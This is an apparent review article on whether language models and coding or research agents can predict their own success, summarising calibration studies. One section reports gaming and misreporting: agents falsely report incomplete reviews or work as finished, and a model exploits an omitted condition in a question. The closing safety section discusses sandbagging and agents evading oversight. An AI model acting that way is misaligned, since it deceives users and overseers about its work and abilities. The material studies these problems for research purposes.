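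On unseen sets of tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Greater general ability can't explain both results, because each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. More training examples didn't close the gap.

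The researchers then trained GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses to change its behaviour, without training it further to predict itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally computes what it would say and then identifies the feature it was asked to predict. This would also explain why models failed to predict features of long responses, such as the name of a story's main character.

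A model can predict its own answers without being able to tell when they are wrong. For example, a model that mistakenly believes John Adams was the third president can correctly predict that it will answer "John Adams" and that the second character of its answer will be "o". Binder and colleagues note that predicting correctness depends on a fact about the world that the model can't access directly.

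*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) made much the same comparison, with correctness as the target. The researchers trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether each of the two models would answer it correctly. Neither model had a clear advantage in predicting its own correctness. In the comparison the researchers highlight, Llama scored 77.6% and Qwen 78.2%.

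*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) argues that a model may predict itself best simply because no other model is as similar to it. The study tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, including some that differed only in their random starting values. A model's answers about language matched its own probabilities no better than similarity between models would predict. The study did not train models to predict themselves, so it challenges Binder and colleagues' interpretation more than it fails to replicate their result. The behaviour-change experiment partly answers this objection, because the old and new versions of GPT-4o were closely related.

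*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) reports that models predict their own outputs better than other models predict them, even without special training. But the study didn't control for similarity, and its tasks again concern what a model will output, not whether the output will be correct.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, repeated the self-prediction training and raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 45.8% to 73.6%. But when the model described how it tended to behave across whole classes of situation, the correlation with its measured behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. In their main experiments, models' predictions about themselves fitted other models almost as well. On tests of ability, though, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model, so there was very little self-knowledge to find.

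### A faint private signal

Any test on ordinary questions has much the same problem. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of small models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. They trained probes to predict a model's success from its own activations as it read a question, and other probes to predict the same model's success from a different model's activations. Across all questions, the probes that used the model's own activations did not predict consistently better.

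On questions where the two models' results differed, the model's own activations raised AUROC by 0.015 to 0.034 on two of the three factual sets, in all four models tested. They gave no advantage in mathematics. Looking only at these questions may exaggerate the gain, because a probe that had learned to use the other model's signal of its own success would be misled on them. But that could happen only if the activations contained some information specific to a model.

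*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controls for difficulty more directly, by comparing two answers to the same question. Activations early in the response still carried some information about which answer would be correct. This signal appears after the model has started answering, so it would be more useful for helping an agent decide whether to continue an answer than whether to start one.

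So models probably have a little private information about their own success, at least on factual questions. Moran and Whiting's results suggest that hardly any of it affects their yes-or-no predictions of whether they will succeed.

### When general difficulty is enough

An agent deciding whether to answer, abstain or check its work can often rely on an estimate of how hard the question is for models in general. It only needs to know that it is likely to fail, even if every other model would fail too. Xiao and colleagues trained one small model on the past results of eight models, including its own. When they allowed a 5% error rate, the small model's predictions let Llama 3 70B answer 30% more questions than Llama's own token probabilities did.

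An agent choosing between doing a task itself and giving it to a colleague needs to know more than how hard the task is. Suppose two agents can each complete 70 of 100 tasks. Both succeed on 60, both fail on 20, and each succeeds alone on ten. Knowing exactly which tasks are hard for both would help them avoid the 20 that neither can do, but not divide the rest. Knowing exactly where each agent is stronger would raise the team's total from 70 to 80. If they picked the right agent for 55% of the 20 tasks that only one can do, the total would be 71.

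The agent could get this knowledge without looking inward, by keeping a record of which kinds of task it and its colleague have completed, as the Delegate Game did for the teammate. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted their own behaviour better after seeing some of their past results, though a separate model given the same record predicted it even better. Like recalibration, a record is less useful for new kinds of task.

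If the colleague is a person, the agent may need less self-knowledge. Knowing that language models tend to mishandle old payment code could be reason enough to pass the module to an engineer who has worked on it for years, even if the agent can't tell how it compares with other models.

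## Agents that predict whether they will succeed

The software agent needs to estimate its chance of success to decide whether to rewrite the payment module, even if the same estimate would be just as accurate for other models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested such estimates and the decisions that models base on them. Its three experiments used programming tasks and Llama, GPT and Claude models released between April 2024 and November 2025. The newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their makers have since replaced.

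In the first experiment, each model read 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and estimated its chance of solving each one in a single attempt. It attempted the tasks separately from making the estimates. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model might otherwise solve the task first and base its estimate on the result.

Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, although the prompt included a warning that a failure could be a very costly mistake. Most models were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at making this distinction, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most of the Claude models had a lower AUROC, which measures this ability, than several Llama and GPT models.

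### Nine work contracts

In the second experiment, a model received nine offers of work, one at a time, each for a BigCodeBench task. For each offer, it estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it had to write the program, gaining $1 if the program worked and losing $1 if it didn't. Earlier offers, programs and results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

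At a true chance of success $p$, accepting earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ dollars on average, so a model that wants the most profit should accept whenever $p$ is above one-half. Half of the tasks were ones the model could do. If it accepts a share $a$ of those and a share $b$ of the ones it can't do, its average profit per offer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a - \tfrac{1}{2}b.$$

A model earns nothing if it accepts every offer or declines every offer. With perfect foresight, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, and the model earns $0.50 per offer, or $4.50 over nine offers.

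Barkan and colleagues used 512 sequences of offers, one for each possible order of doable and impossible tasks ($2^9$). They drew the doable tasks from 271 that every model had solved and the impossible ones from 193 that every model had failed, adjusting the selection slightly for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. They left out the 676 tasks on which the original models' results differed. A model could therefore have earned the full $0.50 just by knowing which tasks are hard for language models in general.

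Claude Sonnet 3.5 at first accepted too many offers, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even throughout. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Even after repeated failures, every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%.

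The profitable models had mostly become choosier without becoming much better at telling tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't. Suppose a model accepts a task only when it estimates at least a 70% chance of success. It is offered ten tasks, and its estimates run from 98% down to 71% in steps of three points. In that order, it can do the first, second, fourth, sixth and ninth. It accepts all ten and earns nothing. If past failures had led it to lower every estimate by 17 points, it would have accepted only the first four, succeeded at three and earned $2. Its AUROC would still be 0.72, because the order of the estimates would not change. Its average estimate would have fallen from 84.5% to 67.5%, still well above the 50% of tasks it can do.

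The prompt also told the models that accepting a contract and failing showed overconfidence, and that they should be more judicious afterwards. So some models can act on such advice when they are shown their own record, but they might not have drawn that lesson without being told.

The record also didn't show whether a model would have succeeded at the offers it declined. Its failures could show that it was too bold, but it had little evidence of being too cautious. A software agent that stops working on payment code after two failures will have the same problem.

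### Sensible decisions from inflated estimates

Barkan and colleagues also examined whether the decisions made sense given the estimates. They grouped the offers by how much the model had gained or lost so far and, for each group, found the confidence threshold that best separated accepted offers from declined ones. Nearly all of the decisions fit these thresholds.

These thresholds also indicate how each model weighed gains against losses. At exactly its threshold $p$, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

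$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w),$$

where $u(w)$ is the value it places on having $w$ dollars. Take a model that has no money yet and accepts only above 70%. Setting $u(0) = 0$ and $u(1) = 1$ gives $u(-1) = -0.7/0.3 \approx -2.3$, so it treats losing a dollar as 2.3 times as important as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this way, which explains how a modest fall in stated confidence could go with a large fall in the number of offers a model accepted.

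The researchers conclude that the models decided approximately rationally given their estimates, and did badly because the estimates were too high. "Consistently" would be a safer word than "rationally". The equation makes $u$ rise with money for any thresholds strictly between 0% and 100%, so this part of the analysis could not have detected a model that preferred less money. A model that accepts almost everything will also almost always fit some low threshold. The models wrote the estimate and the decision on one line, so a model may have chosen an estimate to suit a decision it was already inclined to make, as Claude Opus 4.1 seems to have done in the Delegate Game.

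Even so, an agent that consistently bases its decisions on its estimates will decide badly when those estimates are bad, as the tiger agent did when it overestimated how well it could hear. More practice at weighing gains and losses would not help.

### Estimates after every step

For the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a code repository. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or some Python. It estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after each call and again after submitting its work. The researchers tested ten set-ups, five with OpenAI models and five with Anthropic models, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two set-ups.

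The final AUROC was significantly higher than the AUROC after the first call in only four of the ten set-ups, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agents got to know each task. GPT-4o, the weakest model, was the only one that became substantially less overconfident as it worked, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly grew confident on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC. Their confidence then also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. For several of them, the AUROC recovered when the prompt asked them to reflect on the submitted work. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

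### Before, during and after

Kaddour and colleagues measured P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", at several points in a task. Despite the name, a second agent makes the estimate. It runs on the same model as the agent doing the task but can only read files, not run code.

The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines across four files. The models were GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025. In one condition, the estimating agent saw the task and the repository before work began. In others, it saw the working agent's progress after a quarter, half and three-quarters of its steps, or it saw the finished patch. In a further condition, it was prompted to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

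| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Predicted halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Predicted three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Predicted from the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
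| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC from the finished patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Confidence fell while the agents worked and jumped back once there was a patch to look at, from 17% to 61% for Claude. The fall gave little warning of failure, because the average estimates for successful and failed attempts stayed within five points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the attempts that succeeded. Gemini is a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the later two.

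Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked in Barkan and colleagues' experiment, while Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident in this one. The two studies used different models, tasks and procedures. Barkan and colleagues had each agent rate its own progress, whereas this study used an observer instructed to look for signs of confusion. An agent that is three-quarters finished also has an untidy, incomplete solution, which may lead an observer to lower its estimate even if the attempt is going well.

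All three models were slightly better at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success before the work than after seeing the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. On one task involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success in advance because it wasn't sure it could find the right name for a setting. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after reading a patch that looked sound, but the patch failed.

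These comparisons are weak evidence because they rest on only 100 tasks, with between 22 and 35 successes per model. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. None of the before-and-after differences is statistically significant. If seeing the patch made no difference and the three comparisons were independent, all three would point the same way a quarter of the time by chance. The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger because the gaps between predicted and actual success are large.

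### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. Calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The extra work raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the reviewers' estimates fell on working and on broken patches, to see whether the reviewers had found real faults or had only become more pessimistic. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 points on broken ones, so it had only become more pessimistic. Platt scaling corrected its calibration far better, without a second review. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on broken ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. These larger drops on broken patches suggest that the two models found real faults, but neither difference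 is statistically significant ($p = 0.18$ and $p = 0.09$).

In one case, searching for bugs improved the prediction for a failed patch to a library catalogue. The patch added a missing identifier to the list of fields the program should fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success because the small change looked right. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% after following the data further and finding that a later function would drop the new field from the output.

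A second opinion from another model may not help much if both are optimistic. Before the work began, all three models agreed on whether an attempt would succeed (with 50% as the dividing line) for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With bug-finding prompts, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. A small test on 25 tasks also suggested that models favouring their own work isn't the main cause of overconfidence. GPT was more confident in its own patches than in Gemini's, but Gemini was also more confident in GPT's patches than in its own.

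### Problems the model picked for itself

An agent with an open-ended goal also chooses which problems to estimate its chances on. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each on 12 August 2026 and worked on them until 1 September, using search, computation and parallel copies of itself.

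Five of the conjectures listed as open had already been settled in published work. The researchers removed these and other unsuitable entries, including two that the model had answered by exploiting the omission of a condition from the question. For the remaining 87, the model's average estimate of its chance of success was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%, with computer-checked proofs.

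The model's AUROC was nevertheless 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance of success, and five of the other 70. Its estimates were therefore useful for choosing which problems to try first, but not for predicting how many it would solve. The ranking is less certain than the overconfidence, because it depends on only nine successes, several of which were linked problems that shared a proof idea. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model often mistook a plausible way of simplifying a problem for a full proof. For example, it reduced the problem it rated highest, at 90%, to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

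Some of this overconfidence may come from how the agent chooses its tasks. Suppose a model considers 1,000 problems and has a 10% chance of solving each. Its estimates average 10% but vary from problem to problem. If it then keeps only the problems with the highest estimates, it will keep the ones it overestimated most and look overconfident on nearly all of them. The software agent has the same problem when it ranks possible subgoals by how likely they are to succeed. A correction learned on tasks that people assigned may be too small for tasks the agent picks itself.

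### Hard tasks and bad attempts

An agent that recognises hard tasks may still be unable to tell whether its current attempt is going wrong. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor given only fixed features of the task, available before any work began, reached an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified. Systems that monitor agents as they work have scored in the same range. Knowing a task's difficulty helps with deciding whether to start it or which model to use. But to decide whether to abandon an attempt and try again, an agent needs information that distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

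*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) ran two small Qwen agents several times on the same simulated household tasks, to measure separately how well their confidence distinguished between tasks and between attempts at one task. Before any special training, the AUROC was 0.88 and 0.74 between tasks, but about 0.65 for both agents between attempts at one task. The number of steps taken was a better predictor of whether an attempt would fail (0.75 and 0.68), since long attempts tend to fail. Among attempts that had reached the same step, confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 and 0.62, so it contained a little information beyond the step count.

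### Reporting unfinished work as finished

The experiments described so far asked agents for a probability. In ordinary use, an agent usually ends with a report, and the user has to infer from its wording how sure to be. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared such reports with logs of what the agents had done. Twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, reviewed collections of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. Every model's context window was large enough to hold the files.

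An agent got credit for a file if it had seen even one line unique to that file. Agents still missed at least one file entirely in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent reported that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined share of these two outcomes ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to be demanding and caution against applying these rates to all agent work.

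The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that had opened every file missed 32% of them, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted to gaps missed 77%, but a user reading their reports would at least have known to check further.

These false reports could come from poor self-monitoring or from a habit of reporting success. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) favours the first explanation for similar cases, where agents made claims about their work without checking them against the state of the system. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, because graders can't always tell whether the work was done. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read almost all of it. This counts against simple miscounting,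 which would produce false claims mostly when an agent had read nearly everything. It doesn't settle whether the agents never checked or had learned not to mention what they knew.

A model can also make claims it knows are false, and better self-knowledge would not fix that. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to make such claims.

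The problem also occurs in real projects. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from developers' sessions against the agents' logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). Agents had overstated their success in 69% of the 339 claims they withdrew after users challenged them, though that share may be inflated because users may notice broken software more quickly than a faulty explanation. On average, resolving each problem took another 4.3 messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time.

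In one session, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist, without checking whether the code worked. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code had discarded every command because each began with a comment.

An outside checker can catch many of these claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report, the log of the preceding work, and guidance on common kinds of false claim. It scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms, compared with about 80% when the prompt just asked it to find unfaithful claims. Comparing a report with a log is easier than predicting whether a patch will work, but the checker can't catch a mistake that the log doesn't reveal.

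### Whether better self-assessment makes AI safer

An agent that could predict which tasks it would fail would waste less work and break fewer things, because it could decline a task, ask for help or send doubtful work to a human reviewer. Better self-assessment might also help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the goals people intend. An agent that reliably questioned its own reasoning could notice when it was about to go against its instructions, and could give more dependable help with alignment research. These alignment benefits depend on the agent having acceptable goals, since the same skill would help a badly aligned agent pursue its goals more consistently.

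Barkan and colleagues emphasise this risk. Their contract experiment is also a simple model of an agent acquiring resources when failure is costly. An agent trying to get around human oversight would face a similar decision, because a failed attempt could expose it. People who misuse an agent would also benefit if it avoided actions likely to fail and attract attention. On this view, agents' overconfidence currently gives some protection.

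Overconfidence may make deception easier to detect. Suppose a model wants to hide its ability by scoring 40 out of 100 on a test. It believes it can solve 80 of the questions, but it can solve only 50, all of them among those 80. If it tries to answer half of the 80 and deliberately fails the rest, it will get only about 25 right. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to fall short of their target scores by enough for evaluators to notice. They add that calibration could improve quickly, so nobody should count on this protection lasting.

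Kaddour and colleagues conclude from the same weakness that people should keep overseeing agents and not rely on the agents' self-assessments, especially when the stakes are high. They don't think bug-finding prompts justify relaxing that oversight.

Who can see an agent's estimate of its own success partly determines how far a company can get the benefits without the risks. The company can recalibrate the agent's stated confidence, or check its reports against the logs, without giving the agent the results. This tells reviewers which work to distrust without making the agent better at judging which risks to take. The approach works when someone can review the output before it matters. But an agent that works alone for days on an open-ended goal makes hundreds of decisions that nobody reviews, and for those it can rely only on its own estimate.

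## Confidence during long research tasks

An agent that works alone for a long time needs to notice problems while it can still change its approach. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how early in a research task an agent's uncertainty begins to predict whether its answer will be right.

The researchers used five open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, and questions from three benchmarks. BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh, contain questions about facts that take persistent searching to find. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level academic questions. The agents could make up to 80 tool calls to search Google and read web pages, and they attempted each question eight times. At every step, the agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers also recorded four measures based on token probabilities.

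The final confidence figure separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, ranging from 0.74 to 0.92. Halfway through a run, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. Combining several signals didn't help, and using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62. In tests with two of the models, the final confidence figure also beat comparing the answers from all eight attempts, except on Humanity's Last Exam.

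The agents were still badly overconfident at the end, with an average confidence of 65% and a success rate of 31%. Their final confidence figures were still useful for ranking answers.

### Changing direction

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one BrowseComp run, the agent had to name a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

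| Step | Action | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for a headmaster who became an ambassador in the 1970s | 70% |
| 2 | Try a similar search in different words | 65% |
| 3 | Search for a headmaster whose student won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Search for a laureate whose headmaster became an ambassador | 55% |
| 5 | Read the Wikipedia page on Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Look for Nobel winners among his school's former pupils | 90% |
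| 7 | Confirm the answer | 95% |

The agent changed direction at steps 3 and 4. Its first two confidence figures were for searches that it soon gave up, and its lowest was for the search that led to Bartels, the correct answer. A rule that halted the agent when its confidence fell below 60% would have stopped it just before it succeeded.

The researchers counted switches by searching for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run, compared with 69.7% of runs on BrowseComp-zh and 36.9% on Humanity's Last Exam. The true numbers are probably higher, because in 200 runs checked by hand, this method found only about three-quarters of the switches, with almost no false positives.

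Confidence became more informative after the last switch. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp questions of medium difficulty, AUROC rose from 0.54 just before the last switch to 0.82 five steps after it. It also rose on easy questions (by 0.20) and hard ones (by 0.25), so difficulty alone doesn't explain the change. But these later steps also come near the end of a run, when the agent has seen most of its evidence, and the analysis doesn't separate the effect of the switch from the effect of having more evidence. An agent also can't use the last switch as a cue, because it can't know that a switch is the last until the run is over.

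A comparison with TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, gives some further support to the path-switching explanation. Agents switched paths in only half of those runs, and the halfway AUROC for three of the models was between 0.66 and 0.78, compared with about 0.59 on the research tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that command-line work commits an agent to its early choices, because each command can change files that later steps depend on. But the two kinds of task also differ in many other ways.

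The wording of the confidence question may also contribute to the weak early signal. In the main experiments, the agent estimated the chance that its next step would turn up useful information, not the chance that its final answer would be right. The researchers tried two other wordings with one model and saw the same pattern, but both asked whether continuing on the current path would lead to the right answer. If the agent then changes path, its estimate can be accurate and still fail to predict the result. None of the three wordings asked the agent how likely it was to succeed, allowing for changes of path. That question might not help much either, since coding agents' estimates of eventual success improved little as they worked.

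### Restarting or intervening midway

Li and colleagues report that 62% of runs fail on average. Based on their published averages for confidence, if we flagged every run below 80% at the halfway point, we would catch about 38 of the 62 failures in 100 runs, but we would also flag 18 runs that go on to succeed. If we instead flagged every finished run below 90%, we would catch about 47 failures and flag only 6 successful runs.

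The researchers then compared two ways of using confidence, with two models on all three benchmarks. In one, the agent paused to reflect and make a new plan whenever its confidence fell below 80%. In the other, it finished the run and, if its final confidence was below 90%, started again with a warning that its previous answer was probably wrong. It could make up to ten attempts. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy in every case.

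Restarting has advantages besides better timing, because the agent can work without the misleading pages it read the first time and knows which answer to distrust. No agents restarted midway or at random, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from waiting for a better confidence figure. Restarting also suits web research because reading a page leaves nothing to undo, whereas the software agent may already have changed the payment module by the time it doubts its work.

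A run can contain early warning signs that the agent's stated confidence doesn't reflect. Li and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and look for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, GLM-5.1's warnings had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence was more predictive, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the warnings.

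### Why final confidence worked here

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, models that reviewed finished patches did little better than chance. That result is uncertain because the study used a small number of tasks, but the uncertainty is probably not large enough to explain the gap between the two studies.

Success may be easier for an agent to judge on research tasks than on tasks that require a patch. An agent can compare Bartels with each clue in the question, and if it finds nobody who fits, it can tell that it has failed. But a patch can look right and still fail tests that the agent never sees. Final AUROC averaged 0.89 on BrowseComp and 0.79 on Humanity's Last Exam, where looking things up probably settles fewer questions. These scores are consistent with the explanation but don't test it. The distinction between research and programming can't fully explain the difference, because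 final confidence on TerminalBench had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87. Agents on TerminalBench run commands and see the output, which gives them a partial check on their work.

Another difference is that the research agents rated themselves, whereas a separate session of the same model reviewed the patches. But one of Li and colleagues' alternative wordings also used a separate call to the model, and its estimates still became much more predictive at the end. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, coding agents rated their own work, and their ratings did not reliably improve by the time they submitted it. Self-rating therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for estimates to improve by the end of a task.

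The separate call had the whole record of the run, including every failed search, whereas the patch reviewers had the finished code and the repository but could not run anything. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) provides some evidence that the full record is useful. It found that, across five models and four sets of multi-turn tool-use tasks, asking a model to assess its whole run was the best low-compute method in most settings. Comparing several complete runs often worked better but required much more computation.

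A direct test would give one judge the same finished work with and without the record, and with and without permission to run it. None of these studies did that, so the explanations based on the task and on the visible evidence remain untested.

### When uncertainty should fall

By the end of a run, an agent has also learned things that should have removed some of its doubt. A running total of uncertainty doesn't reflect this. Oh and colleagues write the total for a run of $T$ steps as

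$$U(\mathcal F_{\le T}) = U(E_0,O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl[\,U(A_i \mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1}) + U(O_i \mid A_i,E_i)\,\bigr].$$

Here $E_0$ is the task, $O_0$ is the user's first request, and $A_i$ and $O_i$ are the action and observation at step $i$. $E_i$ is the state of the environment at that step, including the conversation record. No term can be negative, so the total cannot decrease.

Suppose a customer has not given a travel date, and a flight-booking agent thinks four dates are equally likely, so its uncertainty about the date is 2 bits. The agent asks, and the reply removes that uncertainty. But the total uncertainty summed over the run rises by 2 bits, because the agent could not have predicted the reply. An agent that always books the earliest date without asking adds nothing to the total, but it will be wrong three times out of four. The total measures how unpredictable the run was,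 which is a poor guide to whether the booking is right.

Oh and colleagues therefore propose subtracting information gained from an agent's uncertainty when it consults a user or a tool and gets back evidence that is factual or consistent with what it has stored. Other actions would carry uncertainty forward. Simpler methods performed weakly in their measurements. When they averaged token-based measures and verbal confidence over each run on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.69 for GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. These results are a reason to look beyond averages, but they don't show that the proposed subtraction works.

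A good search can also raise uncertainty. If an agent is 90% sure of Bartels and then finds another headmaster who fits equally well, its confidence should drop to about 50%, which raises its entropy from 0.47 bits to 1. Evidence reduces uncertainty on average but not every time. The tiger agent, for example, becomes less certain when the second sound it hears comes from the other side. A false web page that happened to agree with the agent's notes could wrongly lower its uncertainty.

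Multiplying the confidence figures from each step has the same fault as adding up uncertainty, because it treats each abandoned search as something the answer depends on. For the seven steps of the headmaster run, the product is 11%, although the agent ended at 95% confidence and was right. Even if the answer did depend on every step, the product could mislead when steps share causes, as in the coin-toss example from Lin and colleagues.

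### Carrying doubts in memory

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) uses such a product to define the chance that a run is free of critical errors, but its working system is more flexible. The agent writes a confidence figure and an explanation of its doubts after each action it proposes, and both stay in its memory for later steps. If the figure is below a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 0.95, the agent rereads its explanation before acting and generates three alternatives. It then scores each proposed action by the combined confidence of the alternatives that chose it, so an action chosen by two alternatives at 0.8 each would beat an action chosen by one at 0.95.

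For example, in one task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent had to examine a bowl with a desk lamp. It found the bowl on a desk but saw no lamp. For its fourth action, it proposed looking around again, with a confidence of 0.80, but noted that this was unlikely to help because it didn't know where the lamp was. After reflecting, it went to search a shelf instead. It later found the lamp at a dresser and finished in ten actions. An agent without this system kept picking up the bowl, examining it and putting it back until it ran out of its 50 actions.

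| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Doubts kept in memory, no reflection | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection, doubts not kept | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% |
| Six samples and a majority vote | 69.5% | 37.1% |

Reflection accounted for most of the gain on both ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Majority voting, which ignores stated confidence, produced more than half of the full system's improvement. Some of the benefit may therefore come from generating several options, regardless of whether the agent's confidence indicates when they are needed. On a benchmark of open-ended research reports, the method raised a Gemini 2.5 Pro system's score from 50.6 to 52.0 out of 100, with Gemini 2.5 Pro also grading the reports.

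Reflection also made the agent more confident in over 90% of cases in the researchers' tests of different thresholds. This is partly because the agent keeps revising until its confidence passes the threshold or it reaches a limit, which favours plans that sound certain. Confidence often rose more on failed tasks than on successful ones, a problem that Zhang and colleagues call "delusional confirmation". In those failures, the agent's initial doubt was justified, but reflection reduced it. The overall effect on ALFWorld was still positive. Of 140 tasks, the new agent solved about 20 that the ordinary one had failed, and failed about five that the ordinary one had solved.

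### Separating beliefs from decisions

An ideal planner keeps a probability for every situation it might be in, but a language agent can't list them all. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) replaces these probabilities with a list of short claims in plain English, each with one of seven labels, from "confirmed" through "possible" to "unknown". One model updates the list after each observation. A second model chooses the next action from the goal, the list and the latest observation, without the earlier history.

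In a cooking game, for example, the list labeled a room's south exit "possible". After the agent opened a door, the label changed to "confirmed", while the cookbook's location stayed "unknown". The second model could then treat the exit as a fact and the cookbook as something to look for.

Singh and colleagues trained the two models together with reinforcement learning. The acting model earned a reward for completing the task. The belief model also earned rewards for using a range of labels and for making claims that another language model judged to match the true state of the game.

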